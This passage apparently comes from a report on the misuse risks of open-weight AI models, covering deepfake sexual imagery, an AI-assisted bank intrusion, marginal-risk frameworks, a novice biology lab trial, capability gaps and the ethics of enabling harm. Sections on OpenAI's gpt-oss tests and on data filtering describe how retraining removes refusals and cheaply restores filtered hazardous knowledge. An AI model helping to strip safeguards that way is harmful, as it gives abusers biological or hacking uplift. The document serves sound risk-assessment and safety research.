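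|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Included | 37,075 | 76,000 | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Filtered out | 186 | 900 | 17% |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 28,000 | 41% |

Version 2 has about 200 times fewer sexual variants than version 1, which Kamachee and colleagues treat as a success for filtering. But it also has about 80 times fewer variants of other kinds. Most of the drop happened because people stopped building on the model, and the smaller share of sexual variants accounts for only a factor of about 2.5. Some users said they left because of the filter, so it may have reduced sexual variants partly by making the model less popular overall.

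People may not have made fewer sexual images overall, even though version 2 had few sexual variants. Version 1 was already on thousands of computers, and anyone who disliked the filtered model could keep using version 1. Such a filter would probably do the most good in the first capable model a developer releases, before people have an unfiltered one to go back to.

Kamachee and colleagues warn that the same is happening with video models. They searched Reddit and sites that share altered models for sexual and other uses of ten popular families of open video models. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of the search results for sexual models on Civitai and a related site, but only 41% of the other results. Alibaba had reported in a single sentence, without details, that it filtered its training data, so either the filter was weak or people found it easy to undo.

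The wider claim that a few models are used disproportionately for sexual content is less well supported. Wan made up 94% of the finished sexual videos on Civitai and 91% of the others, about what its general popularity would predict. Two other model families on the list, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video, exceeded their normal share on only one of three measures. These searches also counted all sexual content, including pictures of people who don't exist and of consenting adults.

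Developers rarely say what they do to prevent this abuse. None of the technical reports for the ten model families mentioned a gradual release or testing what the model could do after someone had retrained it for sexual content. Five of the families had licences that forbade sexual images of people without their consent, but such terms are unlikely to deter anyone who intends to make them. When Kamachee and colleagues asked the developers for details, only one replied, briefly.

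Model-sharing sites also affect how easy the abuse is. In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. The news site 404 Media called this a major blow to the people who make such images. Users then copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, whose rules also forbade them. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

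In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that people often use to advertise models for this kind of abuse. They found more than 29,000 models, though they caution that such a word doesn't prove what a model is for. Like a count of onion sites, this total counts each model once, whether it has no users or a million.

The re-uploads support the common objection that such bans are useless once a model is out. Kamachee and colleagues reply that small obstacles stop casual users, and cite research finding that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while a boy who wants a nude picture of a classmate has no legal substitute. He might try harder or lose interest. Many of the abusers are teenagers with little technical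 skill, so a fair number would probably lose interest, but nobody has measured how many images the Civitai ban prevented.

Some governments now hold the people who make and share models partly responsible for abuse. Britain has banned adapting a model to produce child abuse images and distributing such a model. Developing one can lead to up to five years in prison. In Arkansas, the attorney general can sue the developer of an image generator that someone used to make deepfakes, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. The Arkansas law matters more for a general-purpose release because it can apply to a developer who never intended the abuse.

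Kamachee and colleagues think developers could prevent much of this abuse without giving up open releases, and they don't conclude that open models do more harm than good. But they admit that a model needs nearly the same abilities to make sexual images with people's consent as without it, so stronger protections will also limit what some legitimate users can do.

### Criminals and armed groups

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee, relying on public reports, says the attacker used a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Both the tool and the model are dual-use. The tool was made for penetration testing, in which people attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

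This recorded incident doesn't prove that the attack depended on the release of the weights. DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service, so the attacker may not have needed a private copy. He might also have managed with a closed model or older software. A list of incidents can't show whether the release mattered, though experiments can help.

In early 2025, Europol announced 25 arrests in an international operation against a group that made and shared AI-generated child abuse images. Kamachee and colleagues report that the group's online community had hundreds of members. The arrests are good evidence of organised abuse, but they don't show which models the members used.

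Much of the writing about armed groups concerns what they might do. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a project by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, on how malicious groups could get hold of AI. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), also written for UNIDIR, examines the growing risk that open-source AI will spread among such groups. Governments have good reason to study that risk before anything happens, but forecasts should be kept separate from documented abuse such as the bank attacks. The lack of recorded incidents is not very reassuring, because a group that planned an attack with a model on an offline laptop would be among the users least likely to appear in any record.

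## Experiments on how much an open model adds to an abuser's abilities

Someone who attacks a bank with the help of an open model might have succeeded without it. A release's marginal risk therefore depends on both what abusers do with the weights and what they would have done without them. Nobody can observe the same attacker in both situations, so researchers compare models with one another, or compare people who have a model with people who don't.

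### Six steps for one misuse

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024) sets out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of a particular misuse. The paper applies them to two misuses and finds considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images but little for the automated search for security flaws in software. The second estimate shows how quickly such findings can become outdated.

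1. Describe the threat. Lone hackers, small groups or governments use a model to find flaws that let them break into other people's software.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had programs that search for flaws automatically, and an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to find them all.
3. Describe the existing defences. Careful organisations protect their systems in layers, so that one flaw isn't enough, and many pay outsiders to report flaws.
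4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which an abuser had successfully automated this search with an open model. They also doubted that keeping a model closed would help much, because an attacker's request can look the same as that of a programmer who is checking her own code.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. They can run the same models on their own software, which they can examine more closely than an attacker can.
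6. State the assumptions. The estimate assumes that defenders will keep having the better tools, that they will use them, and that better models won't tip the balance towards attackers.

The low estimate was reasonable in early 2024. But Nathan Lambert, who tracked downloads for *The ATOM Report*, now thinks the cyber risks of AI have started to materialise. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) dates the change to October 2026, when researchers disclosed a rush of critical flaws in widely used software. He is writing about AI models in general, so this doesn't show how much open ones add, but it is a good reason to return to the sixth step and check whether the assumptions still hold.

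Kapoor and colleagues also applied their steps to seven existing studies, each about a different misuse, and judged six incomplete. Four, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, had no evidence of marginal risk. The dangers they describe may still be real, but the studies don't show that open models increased them.

The term "marginal risk" has caused some confusion, so the framework's creators explained on the website AI Snake Oil that it means risk compared with closed models and other technology, not low risk. They also acknowledge that the framework can't determine whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit and doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

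### What to compare a new model with

An estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. AI developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. The paper warns that with a post-AI baseline, each new model can look safe compared with the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

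Suppose a kind of attack succeeds 2% of the time without AI, and each new open model raises the rate by one percentage point. A rule that allows any release adding less than two points to the current rate would allow all of them. After ten releases, the attack would succeed 12% of the time, six times as often as at the start, even though every developer obeyed the rule. A rule that limited the total increase to five points above the original 2% would block the sixth release.

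Developers reply that withholding a model protects nobody if a competitor has already published an equally dangerous one, and that legitimate users lose whatever the withheld model does better. Some companies have built this reasoning into their safety policies. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy analysis from GovAI, an AI governance research centre, these companies may lower their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI considers marginal risk generally a sensible measure and easier to estimate than total risk.

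The reply is sound for one developer deciding alone, but as a rule for the whole industry it lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects less to any one company's choice than to treating such choices as normal when developers should be coordinating to avoid unacceptable risks. Coordination may well fail because it would require many companies in rival countries to take part. But a developer can at least publish both comparisons, one with the best open model already available and one with a fixed date before such models existed.

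If a new model adds little danger because it is barely better than the open models people already have, it probably adds little benefit too.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier developers had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of an open model's risk, since a determined attacker will retrain the model.

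They imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning and millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a model like it from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on specialist biology questions while it searched the web, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They compared the results with o3, a leading closed model from OpenAI, and in biology also with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

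The biology training worked, partly because the model no longer refused. The retrained version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

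The hacking training barely helped. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any test, and in simulated computer networks every model, including o3, failed completely without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. It failed mostly because it used its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too soon, and more hacking practice didn't fix these problems.

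OpenAI based its decision on two questions. The first was whether attackers could bring the model up to what OpenAI calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that attackers could not. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, and the retrained model was mostly weaker than o3. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI thought it would not, because another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most tests.

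The second answer is less reassuring than it sounds, because it rests on the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI released, without web search. The version an attacker might make was generally the best open model in the comparison. On one new test of diagnosing failed laboratory procedures, both versions beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin. But nobody retrained the other models for the comparison, and retraining might have let them catch up. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the increase in biological risk is small, which seems fair on this evidence.

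The researchers also list what the test could have missed. Their training material was limited and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. An attacker might get more out of the model with better tools, or by teaching it the biology that OpenAI had removed from its training data. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the hard steps of an attack, and they measured what the model could do by itself, not what a person could do with it. The test used only the methods available in August 2025, but anyone with a copy of gpt-oss can try methods invented later.

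*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, objects that OpenAI compared its model with a shifting baseline, used its own framework and had no outside oversight. SecureBio's involvement only slightly addresses these objections, since OpenAI still made the decision itself. The article adds that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. Wallace and colleagues, who also worry about the shifting baseline, write that developers should consider total risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach a high or critical level without a clear jump in any one of them.

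### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model that does well on biology questions may still be of little use to a novice in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The baseline was therefore internet access without AI, unlike in the main comparisons in OpenAI's test.

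The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They received only safety training and a short course on using AI, and had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together were a simplified model of making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate with AI of between 1.6% and 17%, so the result is compatible both with AI hindering novices and with AI more than doubling their chances.

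The interval is wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

The other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results,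 so it deserves less trust than the planned comparison, although it uses much more of the data.

The participants weren't very good at using the models. Two in five of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The models also often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn from a video than from a written description.

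One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, which would presumably welcome a reassuring result. But the researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people who judged and analysed the work didn't know who had used AI. The trial's scope is a bigger limitation. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which might stop many would-be attackers whether or not they had AI. They were also all beginners, so the trial can't show how much a model would help a trained biologist.

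The models in the trial are now old. It began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, while GPT-5 arrived nearly three-quarters of the way through and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that current models could do.

### How far open models trail closed ones

All the models in the trial were closed, so the results apply to open models only once those have caught up. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute, open models are generally four to eight months behind closed ones. By that estimate, anyone could download models as good as those in the trial by about the spring of 2026.

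AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives a separate estimate for hacking. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks, from those a technically minded beginner could manage to those that need an expert, and on simulated company networks. One network requires a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. For each open model, the testers looked for a closed model that performed about equally well and counted the months between the two releases.

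GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On the 32-step attack it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month estimate is more reliable because it comes from many more tasks. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

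Other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of hacking ability from the research organisation Epoch AI, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that another open model, Kimi K3, was significantly weaker than the newest closed models when the British institute and its American counterpart tested it in July 2026.

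Open models can become more dangerous even if the gap between them and closed models stays the same. Closed models improved sharply at hacking in the spring of 2026. In July AISI couldn't say whether open models would follow, but by December they had. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open model whose weights came out in November matched a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks. The gap was still about five months, but abusers could now download models far better at hacking than those available a year earlier.

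How much harm an open model adds depends partly on how well the safeguards on closed models work. If they stopped nobody, an open model that is five months behind would give abusers only privacy and a lower price. For example, one task cost $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. But if the safeguards stop most abusers, those people first get a new ability when someone releases an open model that has it.

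A short gap between the best closed models and equally capable open ones also limits how much harm one developer can prevent by withholding its model's weights. Suppose the developer of the best closed model publishes its weights on the first day, and abusers then do 10 units of harm a month with them. The early release adds 50 units of harm if another company would have released an equally capable open model five months later, and 600 if nobody else would have done so for five years. These figures assume that the early release doesn't affect when other companies release their models, so they are too low if it makes those companies hurry. The first five months may also be the worst, because defenders have had no time to prepare.

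During the gap, defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before abusers get similar models without safeguards. An organisation that makes no repairs gets no benefit. If a hospital needs *d* months to repair its systems and the gap is *g* months, it is exposed for *d* − *g* months, or not at all if *g* is larger than *d*. A hospital that needs eight months was exposed for at most two months when the gap was six to ten months, and is exposed for one to four months when the gap is four to seven.

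None of this applies directly to biology. The institute says its estimate covers only hacking, and Anthropic has warned that a defence against an engineered virus could take years. A head start of a few months would therefore do little against such a virus.

### Removing hazardous material from the training data

If developers can't control a model after releasing it, they can try to keep it from learning the most dangerous things in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents about biology with possible uses in weapons. The strictest filter discarded every document with at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, about 8% of the total.

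The filtered models did much worse on questions about this kind of biology. When they couldn't see a list of possible answers, they did no better than chance. The researchers then retrained the models on the missing subject, as an attacker might, for 10,000 steps with about 300 million words and word fragments. The filtered models still knew less than the unfiltered one after this, while safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining. Retraining on harmless text quickly undid one such safeguard but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

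Ten thousand steps of training cost little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues had already argued that an attacker who can afford 100 steps can probably afford thousands, and that the real obstacle is collecting good material. The material and test questions they borrowed for their experiment had cost other researchers over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to put together.

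Maiwald and colleagues trained models that work with proteins instead of language and left out all proteins from viruses. This made the largest model noticeably worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, although most of the decline came from a single family of viruses and the results for some others hardly changed. When the researchers retrained it on the missing proteins, it recovered almost completely, for $47 to $79 of computing. Recovery cost more for larger models, but even the highest cost was small. Filtering therefore protects a model much less when anyone can download the removed data from a public database than when the data is hard to collect.

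A filter also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a relevant passage. A second safeguard, added after training, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The researchers note that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model. That is true of a simple fact, but less so of a technical paper that a novice can't understand without help.

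The models in these experiments lost little ordinary ability. The filtered language models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense, though O'Brien and colleagues admit that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests don't detect. In the protein experiment, the models kept almost all their skill with non-viral proteins.

More precise filters can reduce the loss further. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep related subjects such as biology. An unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model on medical text with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents weakened the model less, and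 an unfiltered one could match it with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The word-level filter left scores on multiple-choice tests of biology, other sciences and the humanities about the same. The filter worked better as the models got larger, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of today's leading models.

When a developer removes knowledge about viruses from a model, the model also becomes less useful to legitimate users who need that knowledge, such as someone developing a vaccine. Tests of unrelated subjects can't detect this loss, just as they couldn't show that a model that knows no medicine would be useless to the rural doctor.

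Filters have had mixed results in real releases. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biological sources when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model was about as good at biology as a similar closed model trained without that reduction. A partial cut may leave enough text for the model to learn from.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cut hacking data before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model still matched June's leading closed model in the British institute's December tests, and it was the best open model the institute had tested on those networks. It might have been even better at hacking without the cut. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as "3T-class", which presumably means about three trillion parameters, some 26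 times as many as the larger gpt-oss model has. Few abusers own machines that could run it, so for now its size may protect people more than cutting the data does.

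## Philosophical arguments for giving harms and benefits unequal weight

A developer that knew exactly how many people a release would help and hurt, and by how much, would still have to choose a harm weight, which sets how heavily harm counts against benefit. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about similar choices, such as whether to injure one person to help another, how much to blame someone who sells a gun to a murderer, and how many criminals to let go to avoid jailing one innocent person. Some of their arguments favour the third-party victims of a release, others favour its protected users, and a few could favour either group, depending on the model or on who makes the decision.

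### Harming one person to benefit another

The British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, listed the duties he thought any mature person would recognise, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, repaying favours, and beneficence (making other people's lives better). He listed "not injuring others" separately because he thought it was distinct from beneficence and stricter. He based this on ordinary moral judgement. Most people think it wrong to kill one person to keep another alive, or to steal from one person to give to another, even when the gain is as large as the loss.

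If Ross is right, the harm weight is above one. But his examples trade one life for one life, so they don't show how far above one it is, and he didn't think anyone could calculate it. He called each duty on his list *prima facie*, meaning that it always counts but a weightier duty can override it. For example, a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose should break the promise if doing so would prevent a serious accident. Ross knew of no principle for working out which duty is weightier. He compared the decision to judging how beautiful a poem is on the whole when only some of its qualities are beautiful. A developer who agreed with him would count harm more heavily than benefit, judge each release separately, and accept that the judgement might be wrong.

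Seana Shiffrin (1999), in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, gives a reason to treat some benefits differently from others. She imagines a rich man who wants to give money to the people of a neighbouring island but can't land there or contact them, so he drops cubes of gold worth $5 million each from the air. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and may be better off on balance. Shiffrin thinks the rich man has still done something wrong, because he injured someone who never agreed to be injured in exchange for the gold.

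Shiffrin contrasts him with a rescuer who breaks an unconscious man's arm while saving his life. The rescuer acts rightly because he prevents a greater harm. She calls the gold a pure benefit because it makes the islanders, who were already comfortable, better off without removing or preventing any harm. In her view, preventing a greater harm can justify hurting someone who hasn't consented, but a pure benefit usually can't, even if it is large.

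An open release looks a lot like the gold drop. The developer can't choose who gets the model, may take some care, and knows that somebody will probably get hurt. The victims are worse off than the man with the broken arm, because he got $5 million, while a schoolgirl whose classmate uses the model to make a nude picture of her gets nothing.

But open models can also protect users from harm. An Airbnb guest who gets a quicker answer about the boiler gains only a convenience, while a dissident who can ask a question without leaving a record may avoid prison. Shiffrin's distinction therefore favours the schoolgirl over the guest, but not clearly over the dissident. It doesn't favour the dissident either, because Shiffrin's rescuer hurts and helps the same man, while a release hurts one person and protects another.

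The distinction is also hard to apply to someone like the rural doctor who saves half an hour a day. Her gain can be described as extra free time or as relief from exhaustion, and almost any benefit can be described in both ways. Shiffrin partly answers this problem by treating harms as conditions that are bad in themselves, such as pain, injury and disability, and not simply as being worse off than one might have been. By that standard, the doctor's gain is mostly a pure benefit, unless the typing was making her ill.

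### Cars, knives and other useful things that kill people

A strict rule against harming some people to benefit others would forbid many ordinary activities. The World Health Organization estimated that 1.19 million people died on the world's roads in 2021. Carmakers know that people will die in crashes involving the cars they sell next year, and could predict roughly how many. Yet hardly anyone thinks selling cars is wrong, even though many car trips are for convenience or fun.

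People can accept cars and still give harm extra weight, because there are other reasons to accept cars. Some of those reasons apply poorly to open models.

A risk is easier to justify when the people who bear it also get most of the benefit. About 40,000 people die on American roads in a typical recent year, roughly one American in 8,000, and most Americans would presumably accept that risk rather than live without cars, ambulances and delivery vans. The risk from altered image models falls on a much narrower group. Nearly all the children in the Internet Watch Foundation's 2026 images were girls, and few of them had much to gain from an open image generator. A general language model is more like a car, because almost anyone might use one and might also fall for a scam written with one.

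Most road deaths are also accidents, which drivers want to avoid as much as carmakers do, so drivers rarely disconnect their brakes. Abusers, however, will willingly remove a model's safeguards. Kitchen knives are a closer comparison, since some buyers use them to hurt people on purpose. People tolerate knives because they need them for cooking, and because someone with a knife can't hurt very many people before being stopped. The second reason wouldn't apply to a model that could help someone spread a virus.

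A third reason is that drivers have number plates and insurance, so the people they hit can usually identify them and claim compensation, whereas someone running a model at home has neither.

The acceptance of cars therefore rules out giving harm infinite weight, which would forbid any release that hurt anyone. It doesn't show that harms count the same as benefits of equal size. Governments require carmakers to fit expensive safety equipment, and they punish drivers who take needless risks, which suggests that people give road deaths considerable weight even though they keep driving.

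### Doing, allowing and enabling harm

Ross wrote about injuring people, but a developer who publishes a model doesn't personally injure anyone. Most modern work on whether that matters starts from Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In one of her examples, a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but this would send lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. Foot thought the hospital must not make the gas, because the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help. Nobody wants the sixth patient to die, but the hospital would be killing him to help the others. In another example, doctors have enough of a drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. They may save the five, because the one they leave dies of his illness and not of anything they did.

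Publishing a model is not quite like either case. Foot noticed that people use the word "allow" in two senses. A man may allow water to keep running by not turning off a tap, or allow it to escape by pulling out a plug. She thought the second sense was roughly the same as enabling.

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treated enabling harm as a separate category in *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016). Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains their view with examples about a cart on a hill. If Sue pushes the cart and it rolls down and injures Bill, she does harm. If the cart is already rolling and she doesn't put a rock in its way, she allows harm. If she removes a rock that would have stopped the cart, she enables harm. She did something that mattered when she removed the rock, as she did when she pushed the cart, but no complete chain of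 causes runs from her through the cart to Bill.

Nearly everyone agrees about the push and the failure to act, whatever Sue knew or intended, but people disagree about the rock. Barry and Øverland found that people are much more likely to say Sue harmed Bill by moving the rock if she knew he would be badly hurt and she could easily have left it alone. If people judge developers in the same way, they will be hardest on those who knew about a kind of abuse and could easily have prevented it.

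Barry and Øverland think a person should give up more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it. Barry's *Précis of Responding to Global Poverty* describes responsibilities based on enabling as typically "much more stringent" than those based on allowing, but this doesn't quantify the differences between the three. As an example of enabling, he mentions global trade that gives local governments and private actors the means to do harm. Such trade resembles publishing a model more closely than moving a rock does.

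Woollard finds the category of enabling useful but thinks it is a kind of allowing. She also thinks removing a barrier sometimes counts as doing harm. In her example, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, but his car is in its path and would stop it. Bob drives the car away and the boulder kills Victor. Woollard thinks Bob has done harm because he took away Victor's own property while it was protecting him. If the car were Bob's, he would not have to sacrifice as much to avoid moving it.

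Before the release, the classmate's lack of skill and the filters on hosted models protected the schoolgirl. She owned neither protection. The filters belonged to the developer, who is therefore like Bob moving his own car, and this makes the release look more like allowing harm than doing it. But the comparison is too favorable to the developer, because Bob didn't make the boulder, whereas the developer made the model that enables the harm.

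Barry and Øverland also make an exception for harm that has more than one sufficient cause. If an abuser could have done exactly the same with another open model, the new release may not have left the victim any worse off. This exception is the moral counterpart of marginal risk and has the same weakness. If ten developers release equally dangerous models, each could excuse its own release by citing the other nine.

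### Whether the abuser's choice excuses the developer

Anglo-American law often goes further and excuses the first person entirely. According to the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, courts normally relieve the first person of criminal responsibility if a second person's "free, deliberate and informed" act intervenes, provided that the two weren't acting together and that the second person intended the harm or recklessly risked it. Almost every abuser of an open model acts this way, so a moral version of this rule would relieve the developer of responsibility for almost all the harm abusers cause.

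It is hard to say why the rule should be true. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward, 2016) quotes the legal scholar Sanford Kadish, who called the view behind the rule deeply ingrained but admitted that its origin is "a bit mysterious".

Michael Zimmerman (1985), in *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility*, denied that intervening agents are special. He suggested that people excuse the person who acted first because other people's actions are often hard to foresee and control. If so, someone who could foresee what others would do with his help has much less of an excuse. In *Sharing Responsibility*, from the same year, Zimmerman also rejected the idea that there is a fixed amount of responsibility for a harm, so that the more the abuser bears, the less the developer does. On his view, both can be fully responsible for it.

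Foreseeing abuse is easy for a developer with many users, even if it can't foresee who will commit it. Suppose that a model has *N* users and that each has a probability *p* of using it to hurt someone. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*,

and the expected number of abusers is *Np*. With *p* at one in 10,000, a man who lends the model to one friend runs a 0.01% risk. A developer with a million users can expect about 100 abusers, and the chance of having none is far too small to matter. It can't name any of the 100, but it can be as sure that they will exist as a carmaker can be about next year's crashes.

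This also weakens another common defence, that an enabler usually creates a smaller risk than the wrongdoer because the harm happens only if somebody else decides to commit it and succeeds. If there is a 10% chance that a buyer will fire a gun at someone, and a 50% chance that he will hit if he fires, the seller has created a 5% risk and the gunman a 50% risk. Bazargan-Forward points out that the enabler's risk needn't be smaller if the enabler's act can lead to harm through more than one person. Releasing a model to a million strangers is an extreme example.

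Foresight may not be the whole explanation, though. The release doesn't produce a picture of the schoolgirl until the boy uses the model to make one, and someone who supplies only part of the cause may bear less responsibility even if he foresees the result perfectly. If so, a freak accident that supplied the rest of the cause would reduce his responsibility as much as a crime would. The developer's responsibility would also depend on how much the model contributed. It would be large for an image model that needs only a photograph and a click, and small for a language model that corrected the spelling in a scam letter.

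Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that intention matters more than whether a second person intervenes. In his example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the man Omar loved, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting him to take revenge, and Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone. The law would not hold Stringer liable for the murder, but Blomberg thinks he is as blameworthy as if he had fired the gun himself. Omar is fully blameworthy too. Blomberg also thinks that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's crime can be blameworthy, but less than fully.

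Most developers don't want anyone to abuse their models, so they belong at most in that last group. Someone who alters a model to undress women in photographs and then publishes it is much closer to Stringer.

Bazargan-Forward adds that the enabler may have to pay for the damage. In one of his cases, an employee carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal uses it to wreck someone's property. If the vandal escapes, the owner may demand compensation from the employee. The vandal has still behaved worse, because she wronged both the owner, by damaging the property, and the employee, by making him a contributor to damage he never wanted.

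By this reasoning, a developer might owe the schoolgirl compensation if nobody can find the person who made the picture, even though that person behaved far worse than the developer. Compensation would also partly answer Shiffrin's complaint about the gold. But it would work badly if nobody could tell which model made the picture, and it can't help anyone who has died in an epidemic.

The argument from the bulldozer to the developer has a gap, however. Leaving the keys in was careless because the employee had no good reason to do it. A developer may have excellent reasons to publish a model, including helping the doctor and the dissident. Taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustified, and a developer needs the harm weight to work out whether publishing is justified. Zimmerman, Blomberg and Bazargan-Forward give good grounds for not ignoring a harm just because someone else commits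 it, but their arguments can't supply the harm weight without already assuming something about it.

### Control and the last moment to use it

Dries Buytaert, who created the website-building software Drupal, made a more practical proposal for dividing responsibility in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He argues that people should answer for the choices they control. The developer controls how it trains and tests a model and whether to release it. A site that distributes models controls which files it checks and who can download them. A company that builds the model into a product decides what data and tools the product can reach and which actions need a person's approval. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

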